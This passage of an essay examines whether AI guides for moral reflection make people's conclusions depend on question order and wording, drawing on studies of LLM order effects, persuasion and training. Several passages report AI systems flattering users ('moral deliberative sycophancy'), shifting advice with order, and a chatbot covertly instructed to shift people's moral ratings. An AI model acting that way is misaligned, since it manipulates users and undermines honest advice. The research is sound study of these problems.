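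Lasting change would be another sign of learning. Horne and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a utilitarian principle and later to judge many dilemmas, including one about killing a patient for his organs. Most people reject the killing even though it would save more lives. After judging this dilemma, participants agreed less with the principle, and the change persisted. A firm judgment about a case led them to revise a principle, as reflective equilibrium recommends. The same step is worrying in the trolley studies only because the judgment about the case depended on where the case appeared in the questionnaire.

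Horne and Livengood add that even genuine ordering effects would not be enough to discredit a judgment, because order also affects memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning. If we distrusted everything that order can affect, we would have to distrust nearly all our beliefs. This seems right as a defense of a person's judgments, but it doesn't show that her reflection has a single endpoint. If a reasonable person's final view depends on the order of the cases, she has more than one possible endpoint, whether or not each order gave her good reasons.

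### From minutes to weeks

In these experiments, nobody tells participants that they have treated two similar cases differently, or asks which answer they would rather change. A guide would do both. Someone who judged Switch first might then withdraw that answer after comparing it with Push, or she might look for a principle that justifies both answers and become more attached to them than if nobody had asked.

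The experiments also mostly use dilemmas that people feel torn about. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside morality in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, and expects the same for everyday moral questions. A change of wording is unlikely to make people approve of torturing a child for fun, for example. But much of a guided reflection deals with conflicts between judgments the person is unsure of, and these are the judgments that order and wording can affect most.

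A long conversation also contains many changes of order and wording, and Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how several such effects combine. With fifty cases in mixed order, effects in different directions might roughly cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out if the first few cases lead the person to a principle that they then use to judge the rest.

The participants in *How stable are moral judgments* answered their six dilemmas a third time, another week later. The odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high for answers that had crossed it the first time, so many of the earlier changes were not lasting changes of mind. Nearly half of the 241 people who completed all three sessions said they had thought about the dilemmas between sessions or discussed them with someone, but only 16 percent said this had changed their mind about any of them. An order effect on judgments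 this changeable might disappear within a week, or it might survive in a principle the person has adopted by then. We can't tell which from an experiment that ends with the last question.

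## How the AI guide changes the path

The questionnaires in these experiments were the same whatever people answered. An AI guide chooses its questions as the conversation goes on, so it has to assess which considerations matter, which judgments conflict and which principle might fit those judgments. If its assessments depend on the order or wording of the conversation, a person could reach a different conclusion even if order had no direct effect on their own judgments.

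### The same considerations in a different order

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested how steady language models are when they give moral advice. It used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about situations an AI agent might face, and split each into a scenario, a consideration in favor of an action and a consideration against it. In one dilemma, someone buying supplies for a charity event can afford enough only by choosing cheap goods made in sweatshops.

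A script played the user, giving the two considerations in either order, in one message or two, and then asking the model what to do. In some versions the user also stated a view, brought up a new fact or chatted about the weather. There were 60 versions of each dilemma and 48,000 conversations in total across four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the advice in each reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94 percent of the time.

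Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model gave the same advice when nothing relevant had changed, without judging which advice was right. Swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation for or against the action in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the considerations over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10 to 24 percent.

The order of the two considerations had no significant average effect when both came in the same message. When they came in separate messages, all four models leaned toward whichever came last. A guided reflection spreads its material over many messages, so it resembles the second case.

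Some of these reversals may come from random variation between runs rather than from order. Tennant and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seed, but they acknowledge that commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt. Cost kept them from trying more seeds, and they didn't compare the reversals with reruns of identical conversations. The lean toward the last consideration is stronger evidence that order affects the advice, because random variation should favor the first consideration as often as the last. All four models now have successors, which could be more or less consistent.

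Adding small talk about the weather or writing a new fact in capital letters made almost no difference to the models' advice. Relevant new facts moved the advice by as much as 0.66 on the two-point scale.

People often finish with whatever worries them most, so it might be sensible to give extra weight to what they mention last, but not when the guide's questions determined the order.

### Rankings that change when two options swap places

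A guide that proposes principles also needs a way to weigh them against each other. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a consistent ranking in five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, with a one-sentence description of an act that violates each. The models saw two violations at a time and had to choose the morally worse one. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity.

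Wasson and colleagues then swapped the two options in every pair, so that situation 1 became situation 2. Five models and six levels of severity gave 30 sets to compare. In 26 of them, the swap changed the ranking that the model's choices implied, or changed whether and where those choices failed to form a ranking.

Randomness can't explain this result, because Wasson and colleagues read the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers. Those probabilities stay the same when the prompt does. A swap between two neighboring principles is enough to count toward the 26 out of 30, but some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to sixth out of seven.

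These results concern the order of two options within a question, not the order of questions in a conversation. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

No ranking fit 24 of the 60 sets of choices (30 in each order), even by the loosest standard, which requires only that the model lean toward the higher-ranked violation in each pair. Such choices contain a cycle, which makes the outcome depend on which pair comes first. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of military targets. Suppose a model judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tanks, that destroying the tanks is worse than destroying a temple, and that destroying the temple is worse than making the civilians watch. If a guide with these judgments compares two of the harms, then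 compares the worse one with the third, it will always conclude that the third is worst. It will conclude that destroying the temple is worst if it starts with the civilians and the tanks, but that the civilians' experience is worst if it starts with the tanks and the temple.

Averaging the choices hides these differences. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A developer who looked only at averages might conclude that a guide has settled moral priorities, but each user talks to it in one particular order, which the average may not reflect.

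Telling a model which moral theory to follow doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to respond to scenarios from the standpoint of a single theory, such as utilitarianism. They framed each scenario in three ways, translated the replies into logical statements and looked for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the theory and scenario. Larger models may do better, and some of the differences may be defensible because the framings emphasized slightly different moral tensions.

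### How the transcript shapes the next question

A language model bases each reply on the transcript so far, including its own earlier messages. In effect, it assigns each possible next question a probability that depends on that transcript. A different transcript changes these probabilities, so an early question can affect which conflicts the guide raises later.

If Ana's guide begins with the question about her own doctor, the transcript is soon mostly about trust and consent, and the guide may go on to ask about patients' rights and suggest that everyone is owed the truth. If it begins with the dying friend, the transcript is about comfort, and the guide may look for cases in which honesty is cruel. The choice of first question therefore changes what material Ana reflects on, as well as its order.

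Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much a transcript can change a model's stated views. They asked a model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had it debate each topic with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5's stated views shifted in 54.7 percent of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9 percent. When the other model used a persuasion technique instead of debating, the figures rose to as much as 72.7 percent for GPT-5 and 29.3 percent for Claude.

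The models' stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept changing for longer. Reading political texts without debate also shifted their views on political questions, but less, by 7 to 27 percent depending on the model. A person thinking aloud probably puts less pressure on a guide than a model trying to win an argument does, so the guide's views may well shift less in a guided reflection than the models' views did in the debates.

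Even a slight tendency to return to earlier themes could make conversations diverge. Imagine a guide with two themes, honesty and kindness, for which the probability that the next question is about honesty is

(1 + h) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of questions so far and h is the number about honesty. The first question is a coin toss, and each later question makes its theme a little more likely to return. Over ten questions, every split from zero to ten questions about honesty is equally likely, with a probability of 1/11. So in 2 out of 11 conversations, or 18 percent, the person hears about only one theme. If each question were a separate coin toss, this would happen in 2 out of 1,024. Mathematicians call the process Pólya's urn. It shows how chance early on can shape a whole conversation, but how often real guides return to earlier themes is an empirical question. A guide with instructions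 to vary its topics might do the opposite.

In Tennant and colleagues' experiment, the first consideration had less influence than the last, which complicates the idea that early turns dominate. If the models had stuck to what they had already written, the first should have had more influence. The script fixed most of the user's messages in advance, and the models gave advice without choosing which of a person's inconsistencies to raise. The experiment therefore can't show whether early turns steer the choice of later conflicts, and the evidence for that part of the mechanism is indirect.

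The transcript can also change how a model interprets a new fact. In one conversation, a user on vacation asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether to expose wrongdoing at the resort, and later added that armed guards searched everyone who left. Claude advised the user to stay safe, but it also objected that each round had added constraints to justify doing nothing. If the user had mentioned the guards at the start, Claude would have had no such pattern to object to and might have treated the guards simply as a danger.

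### When the guide adapts to the user's view

In two thirds of Tennant and colleagues' conversations, the script had the model begin by asking what the user thought they should do. The user then said that they should take the action or that they should not. A Socratic guide would naturally begin with the same question.

Stating a view moved the final advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models toward that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on the two-point scale. The average shift was small, but in some dilemmas the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points, enough to turn a clear no into a clear yes. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

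The models' justifications shifted too. Tennant and colleagues used a language model to flag replies that seemed to rationalize the user's view, and found more of them when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro advised someone torn between art and a conventional job to think of the job as a patron. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy", meaning the model adapts both its reasons and its verdict to the user.

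It is hard to say how common this is. The flagging model also found rationalizing language when the user had stated no view, and the models' instructions described them as capable of reasoning, which may have encouraged elaborate justifications. But even occasional rationalizing could matter in a guided reflection, because a person can reuse a reason in other cases. Someone choosing a job who accepts that it is fine to compromise on a value to pay for something they love could apply that idea to many other decisions.

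When the guide adapts to the user, the endpoint depends more on what the user happens to say first. If Ana begins by saying, without much conviction, that the carer is probably in the wrong, a guide that supplies reasons for this may make her sure of it. In the formal model by Beisbart and colleagues, the closest equivalent would be a higher weight on faithfulness to the starting judgments, although the guide would be giving that weight to a passing remark.

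A user can also influence a model without giving reasons. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a certain answer. On factual questions, strong claims of this kind corrected 40 percent of the models' wrong answers and made 32 percent of their right answers wrong. On moral questions, both figures were about 37 percent. They conclude that models can't distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions.

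This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only about half the time, no better than guessing, so "right" and "wrong" may have meant little in this test. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It is safer to conclude that these models often changed a moral answer because of a bare appeal to authority or popularity, with rates ranging from about 10 percent for the steadiest model to 68 percent for the least steady.

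People may prefer AI guides that reason from their values, even when those guides disagree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. When participants chose which advisor to ask, their most common choice, at 40 percent, was the one that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favor. Park and colleagues inferred the favored decision from the questionnaire, so this advisor may sometimes have recommended what the participant wanted anyway. But if people do prefer guides that share their reasons, they may follow such a guide away from their first verdict when they would resist one that reasoned from other values. If they instead chose guides that agreed with them, their starting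 judgments would matter even more.

### Conversations that move people toward the middle

Unsteady advice changes the endpoint only if it changes what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they talked to a second chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

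The researchers told the first chatbot to keep its aim hidden while lowering any rating above 5 and raising any rating below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was supposed to lower ratings by bringing up things like the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under, and raise them by emphasizing foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. All of these considerations can be relevant, so the chatbot could push people in either direction by choosing which to mention.

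| Conversation | Average rating before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. Someone who gives an unusually high rating tends to give a lower one next time by chance, and the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up. To check for this, the researchers divided the undiscussed acts into those with high and low initial ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, while those of the discussed acts did, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

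The two-week result is less certain. Between the session and the follow-up, ratings of undiscussed acts that started high fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts barely changed. Some of the lower ratings at follow-up might therefore have occurred without the chatbot. Checking this would require comparing the total change over the two weeks between discussed and undiscussed acts that both started high, but the supplement reports only separate tests of the change during the session and the change afterward. The same comparison for acts with low initial ratings involved only about 20 people.

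The study's abstract also says that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, because the standardized effect sizes were larger at follow-up. But the average ratings changed little after the session, and the difference was not significant in either direction, so the results show at most that the shift lasted.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The researchers take this to mean that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people could notice the attempt and still find it no more convincing than a chat about dogs. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Someone who now thinks less badly of the teacher but would punish him just as much may hold inconsistent views, which a guide could raise next.

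The design makes it hard to tell what caused the immediate shift. Except when someone's rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and an even-handed discussion might have done the same. Someone who rates the teacher's act at 8 may well lower that rating a little after spending five minutes discussing his circumstances, whatever the chatbot's instructions. Since the neutral conversations were about something else, the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of discussing the act at all. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot could have pushed an 8 up to a 9.

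*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, provides evidence that Socratic conversation with an AI system can moderate people's views. It reports two experiments on contentious issues in American politics, with 5,000 participants in total. In the Socratic condition, an AI system prompted people to spell out arguments for their positions. In the first experiment, people in this condition with extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health became more moderate than those who did reflective writing, had an AI system help them regulate their emotions, or had one correct their grammar.

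The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion and was concentrated among people who had low confidence in their initial position, were easily influenced by cues from political elites, or had little contact with the other party. It lasted a month in some cases but not in others.

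An analysis of the conversations suggests that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. They felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. So a guide can favor moderate endpoints without taking a side, and people may not feel it has limited their choices.

Whether this moderation is good depends on the original view. Ana might moderate a harsh view of the carer after considering her father's distress for the first time, which would be an improvement. But someone in 1800 who thought slavery should end immediately also held an extreme position, and questioning that moderated it would have moved them away from the truth. The experiments concerned policy positions, and no participant tried to reach reflective equilibrium. If the effect carries over to moral reflection, a Socratic guide would make some endpoints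 more likely than others before it pointed out any inconsistency.

### Two guides and the same dilemmas

Researchers can separate a guide's influence from mere moderation by randomly assigning similar people to different guides. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* with two chatbots based on GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason from deontological principles, which treat certain acts as wrong whatever good they do, and the other to reason from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

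A total of 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with whichever chatbot they had been assigned and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 on their own once more. Lyu and colleagues scored each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so a person could become more utilitarian without becoming less deontological.

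The two groups had similar scores at the start. After the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had become more deontological, with no significant change in their utilitarian scores. The utilitarian chatbot had the reverse effect. The table shows the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

| Score | Gap right after the conversations | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
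| Deontological inclination | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A gap of 0.90 puts the average person in the deontological group at about the 82nd percentile of the utilitarian group, and a gap of 0.53 puts them at about the 70th. Regression to the mean can't explain the gaps, and neither can a general tendency of conversations to make people more moderate, because both would affect the two groups alike.

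This is the clearest evidence here that a guide's principles can change the judgments of people who start out alike. But Lyu and colleagues tested participants on the same 20 dilemmas the participants had discussed, so two weeks later they may have remembered some of their answers without having adopted a general principle. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which suggests the influence wasn't limited to the cases they had discussed.

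A real guide would probably not have instructions to defend one moral theory. But if it happened to propose a deontological principle early on, and then built on that principle because it was in the transcript, it could end up acting much like the deontological chatbot. The user would have no reason to suspect this, since nobody told the guide to favor a theory.

### From changed judgments to a changed endpoint

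None of these experiments traces a full reflection to its endpoint. Tennant and colleagues studied models advising a scripted user, so nobody's views could change. Lyu and colleagues studied real people over several weeks, but their chatbots did not record people's judgments and principles, look for conflicts among them and continue until none remained. The study also varied what the chatbots argued for, but not the order in which they raised issues.

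A rough calculation shows why the gap matters. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged trolley cases and then read a chatbot's argument against their answer. About a third reversed their answer, 32 percent in Switch and 37 percent in Footbridge. Suppose that order reverses a guide's advice in 22 percent of dilemmas, the top of Tennant and colleagues' range, and that a third of people adopt the guide's view when it disagrees with theirs. When order reverses the advice, the guide agrees with the person in one order and disagrees in the other, so the person's final judgment would depend on order in about 7 percent of all dilemmas (0.22 × 1/3). Over ten independent dilemmas, the chance that at least one judgment depends on order would be 1 − 0.927^10, or about 53 percent.

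All of these assumptions are debatable. The 22 percent comes from one model and may include ordinary run-to-run variation. Everyday dilemmas differ from trolley cases, and a guide that only asked questions might be easier to resist than one that gave advice. The judgments in a real reflection also depend on one another, so the person might later correct a changed judgment or adopt a principle that extends the change to other cases.

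Some of the effect may also fade. Lyu and colleagues found that the gap in deontological inclination shrank by about two fifths in two weeks, even though nobody had challenged the participants' new judgments. In a longer reflection, the guide would keep asking questions during those weeks. It might slow the fading by returning to the principles it had proposed, or speed it up by raising cases against them.

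## Measuring path dependence and reducing it

None of these experiments compared the endpoints of complete reflections, so the 7 percent estimate rests on guesses. In a direct test, a researcher records a set of starting judgments, with the person's confidence in each, and gives the guide the same record in every run. Otherwise the guide's first questions might change the starting point as well as the path. The researcher then varies one feature, such as the order of the questions, the wording of a case or which conflict comes up first, and keeps everything else the same, including the guide's model, instructions and stopping rule.

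Results vary from run to run, so each version needs many runs to test whether two runs of different versions end in different places more often than two runs of the same version.

*HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, shows why the effect of a prompt change should be compared with the variation between identical runs. In three runs with the same settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash had kill rates of 38.7, 40.3 and 45.1 percent. If a word of the prompt had been changed between the first and last runs, the 6.4-point difference might have been attributed to that word. A later revision cut a section of the prompt that never mentioned animals and lengthened a note, and the rate fell to about 4 percent in two runs. That drop is far too large to be chance, although it remains unexplained. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of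 Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, judging shifts in models' political leanings between languages against the variation over four repeated runs.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gives a rough baseline for how often moral verdicts change when a model gets the same scenario again. Madur put 100 scenarios to five models three times each, with reasoning on and off. Depending on the model and setting, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the scenarios. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, order reversed the advice more often, in 13 to 22 percent of cases, which suggests that randomness doesn't explain all of those reversals. But we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. The baseline has to come from the same dilemmas as the test, because verdicts may be less stable on contested scenarios. With reasoning off, all five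 of Madur's models agreed on 79 scenarios. If seven unstable verdicts all fell among the other 21, a third of the contested scenarios would be unstable.

### Forty runs of one reflection

Suppose a researcher runs a simulated Elif 40 times, 20 with the suit conflict first (order 1) and 20 with the local conflict first (order 2). The Elif of the earlier example followed a fixed rule, but this one's answers vary a little. Every run ends either at A, where she keeps Rescue, Suit and Local, or at B, where she keeps Rescue and Distance. All the numbers are invented.

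| Runs compared | Endpoints | Pairs of runs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of order 1 | 16 at A, 4 at B | 64 of 190 (34%) |
| Two runs of order 2 | 6 at A, 14 at B | 84 of 190 (44%) |
| One run of each order | As above | 248 of 400 (62%) |

Two runs with the same order differ 39 percent of the time, averaged over the two orders. Two runs with different orders differ 62 percent of the time, so order adds about 23 percentage points.

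A researcher who ran each order only once would have a 62 percent chance of seeing two different endpoints, and might well attribute the difference to the order. But even if order had no effect and 80 percent of runs ended at A in both orders, the chance of seeing two different endpoints would be 32 percent.

To check whether the 23 points are due to luck, the researcher can shuffle the labels "order 1" and "order 2" among the 40 runs many times. A split at least this uneven would turn up in about 4 shuffles out of 1,000. A handful of runs is not enough for this test. With five runs of each order, even a four-to-one split in one order and a one-to-four split in the other would turn up in about one shuffle out of five.

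The 23 points measure the extra disagreement between runs, not the share of runs that order changed. Order moved the share of runs ending at A from 80 percent to 30 percent, a difference of 50 points. When there are only two endpoints, the extra disagreement is roughly the square of that difference, here 0.5² or 25 points, and slightly less because no run is paired with itself. A difference of 20 points would add only about 4 points of disagreement. Researchers should preferably report both numbers, because the extra disagreement alone could make a sizable effect look trivial.

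More runs from Elif's starting judgments improve the estimate for Elif but not for Ana. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made 1.35 million calls to ten models but based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, because repeating a dilemma provides no information about other dilemmas. A study of guided reflection likewise needs many sets of starting judgments as well as many runs of each.

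### How different two endpoints are

So far, two endpoints have counted as either the same or different. The share of identical endpoints is the simplest measure, but it depends on how finely the researcher records endpoints. In *How stable are moral judgments*, 49 percent of ratings changed over a week if any change counts, but only 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale.

A finer measure goes through the endpoints sentence by sentence. Freivogel's similarity score is based on a distance of this kind, with 2 points for a contradiction and 1 point for a sentence on which only one endpoint takes a view:

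distance = (total points) / (2 × number of sentences)

Elif's pool has four sentences. If she has no view on the judgments she gave up, A and B differ by 1 point each on Suit, Local and Distance, and the distance between them is 3/8, or 0.375. If she now rejects those judgments, each difference is 2 points and the distance is 0.75. A guide therefore has to record whether she only gave up a judgment or now rejects it.

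Distance doesn't measure whether two endpoints are logically compatible, meaning that one person could consistently hold both. A and B are incompatible, because nobody can consistently hold Rescue, Suit and Distance together. Endpoints can be incompatible even when they are very close. If two of Ana's endpoints agreed on 49 sentences and contradicted each other on one, the distance would be only 0.02, but that one sentence might be about whether to move her father to another home. Endpoints that mostly deal with different questions can be far apart and still compatible.

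Counting distinct endpoints shows how many different conclusions a reflection can reach, but it can completely miss an effect of order. Elif has two endpoints under each order, so the count is the same even though order changes which one she usually reaches. The count also tends to grow with the number of runs. An endpoint that comes up 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs.

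These measures all assume that the researcher can tell what the endpoint is, but two runs may end with the same principle in different words, or with different principles in similar words. One solution is to finish every run with the same set of cases, including some that never came up in the conversation, and compare the answers. The person can answer in their own words, and a separate model can classify the answers. When Huang did this with decisions written by language models, judge models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the decisions they both scored, though people may express themselves less clearly than models.

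Researchers should also score principles separately from verdicts. In Madur's repeated runs, the ethical theory a model named as the basis for its verdict varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, more than the verdicts did. If people's reasons vary in the same way, two conversations could lead Ana to the same view of the carer for different reasons.

Runs that have diverged may also converge later. To check, a researcher could compare endpoints when the conversations stop, then give every run the conflicts it has not yet seen and compare again. If the 16–4 and 6–14 splits became nearly the same, order would have affected Elif's views when the conversations first stopped, but not her views after she had considered every conflict.

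### A person cannot start again

Forty runs are possible only because the simulated Elif starts each one with no memory of the others. The real Elif would remember her first conversation, and the views she held at the end of it would be her starting judgments for the second.

Researchers can instead randomly assign different people to different orders. Suppose 20 people take each order and their endpoints split as before. The 50-point difference now estimates the average effect of order. But the 16–4 split no longer measures run-to-run variation, because the four people who ended at B may already have differed from the other sixteen.

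We also can't tell from the average how order affects individuals. Suppose each person always reaches the same endpoint in a given order. The figures would fit a population in which order determines the endpoint for 50 percent of people, all in the same direction. They would fit equally well if order determined it for 90 percent, with 70 percent moving one way and 20 percent the other. If both orders produced a 10–10 split, order might matter to nobody or to everybody. Even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't tell us which endpoints Elif could reach.

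Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong dealt with a similar problem in framing research by showing each person both versions. For a whole reflection, a researcher could have some people go through the same order twice, a few weeks apart, and have others switch orders. If those who switched changed their endpoint more often, order would be a likely explanation. But people might stick to what they remember concluding, which would hide an effect of order. When Keswani and colleagues repeated comparisons of two kidney patients, they shuffled the patients' features and positions to stop participants from recognizing the cases. That can work for such a comparison, but Elif would surely recognize an hour-long argument about a suit.

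Repeated sessions also lose participants. Of the 1,227 people in the kidney study who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions, and the people who stay may be steadier or more interested than those who leave. Keswani and colleagues repeated six cases twice within each session as well as across sessions, so they could compare changes over an hour with changes over days. A guide could easily copy the within-session repeats by asking about a few cases again in the same conversation, to see how much a person's answers vary before attributing any difference to the order.

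The alternative is a simulated copy, a language model given Elif's recorded judgments and told to answer as she would. Researchers can reset a copy as often as they like, but its answers may differ from hers. Earlier research that Huang cites found that models give the same answer to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" far more often than human framing effects would predict. A copy with this tendency would exaggerate the effect of wording. It could also be too steady in other ways, since every model that Madur tested gave the same verdict on at least nine out of ten pairs of reworded scenarios.

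Checking the copies against a randomized experiment would help. If real people's endpoints differed by 50 points between orders and their copies' endpoints differed by 10, the copies would be no use for this purpose. If the copies' endpoints also differed by about 50 points, the copies would be right on average but might still be wrong about which people order affects. If a copy of Elif correctly predicts her endpoint on the path she took, that gives some reason to trust its prediction for the other path, but nobody can check that second prediction directly.

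### Changing how the conversation runs

Randomizing the order, or giving each order to half of the users, is easy and prevents a designer from steering everyone the same way. In the invented example, 55 percent of runs would end at A. But each run's endpoint depends on its order as much as before. Randomizing therefore works well for a survey that averages many people's views, but it does little to help someone who wants to know her own.

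Balancing can also hide a bias. Huang asked models about dilemmas in both approving and opposing terms, with "yes" printed first or second, and then again with neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the balanced yes-or-no questions. With neutral labels, it showed a preference for affirming whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Judged by the balanced test alone, it would have seemed one of the best models. A researcher who tests a guide with only one kind of variation could miss a bias in the same way.

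Showing all the conflicts together and repairing them jointly, as in the suit example, keeps the result from depending on which conflict is repaired first. This is hard for the person, who may have to weigh half a dozen conflicts among thirty judgments at once. The conflicts still appear in some order on the screen, and the guide can only show the ones it has found.

A guide that works through conflicts one at a time can at least revisit the judgments a person dropped. It would record why she gave up each one, so if Elif gave up Local for the sake of Distance and later dropped Distance too, it could ask about Local again. It should also show her how sure she was of each judgment at the start, since her confidence in a judgment may have grown only because she kept it. This makes the conversation longer, and asking about Local a second time might suggest to her that she was wrong to drop it.

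Several guides could each examine the same starting judgments, without seeing one another's work, and propose a first conflict and some repairs. Elif would then see the proposals side by side. This works better than talking to the guides in turn, because each conversation would affect the next. But guides from different companies may not be very independent. In Madur's test, utilitarian and deontological labels made up at least three quarters of the answers across the five model families. Elif could consult five guides and still hear mostly two kinds of principle, and any agreement among them might only reflect what they had in common.

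The last option is to leave the dependence in place and report it, much as Freivogel recommends for different people's equilibria. The guide could tell Elif that she kept Rescue on every simulated path, that her views on Suit, Distance and Local depended on which conflict came first, and where the paths separated. That is more honest than giving her A as the answer. But the other endpoints come from a simulated copy, so she would need to consider whether she could accept them herself. She would also still have to decide about the money, which may be what she came to the guide to settle.

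### Arguing the other side

Asking people to argue against their own view is an old remedy for bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this and three other instructions on language models. They used 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that offered the same two outcomes but reversed which would happen if nobody acted. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is waiting for permission to kill it to end its suffering. In the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers no in both versions neither gives permission nor objects, so the deer lives in the first and dies in the second.

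The table shows average results for eight models.

| Instruction | No in both versions | Yes in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse case, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

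Arguing the opposite side made the models less consistent, and imagining the reverse case made them even less so. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that begins with a cautious "no" may use the later steps to justify it. Reasoning before answering helped by reducing double "no" answers, but only about half of the reduction came from more consistent answers. The other half came from models answering "yes" to both versions, which is just as inconsistent. Some results were also much worse than the averages. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B had to state a principle first, its double "no" answers rose from 49 to 90 percent.

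The eight models were small or older, and the opposing argument was a single sentence, so a more serious attempt might still work. The results also come from models, not people. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made people wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and that didn't measurably reduce the effect of order either. Even so, the results for models suggest that a guide should let a person consider a case before asking for a verdict. If it asks Ana for her verdict on the carer first and for objections afterward, she may defend her verdict instead of looking for objections.

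Someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it could answer "no" to both versions on principle, refusing to intervene in either. A remedy that removed every double "no" would also remove answers based on this belief.

### Training a steadier guide

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried training instead. They had a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, write competing arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The same model then judged the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The model judged every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

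| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training cut the order effect by more than half, but the model accepted the user's framing more often and chose the right moral slightly less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will start from the premise that is easiest to find, the one in the question. If Ana asked a guide trained this way whether a carer should be "lying to" her father, it might give the same answer in either order but be more likely to accept that description.

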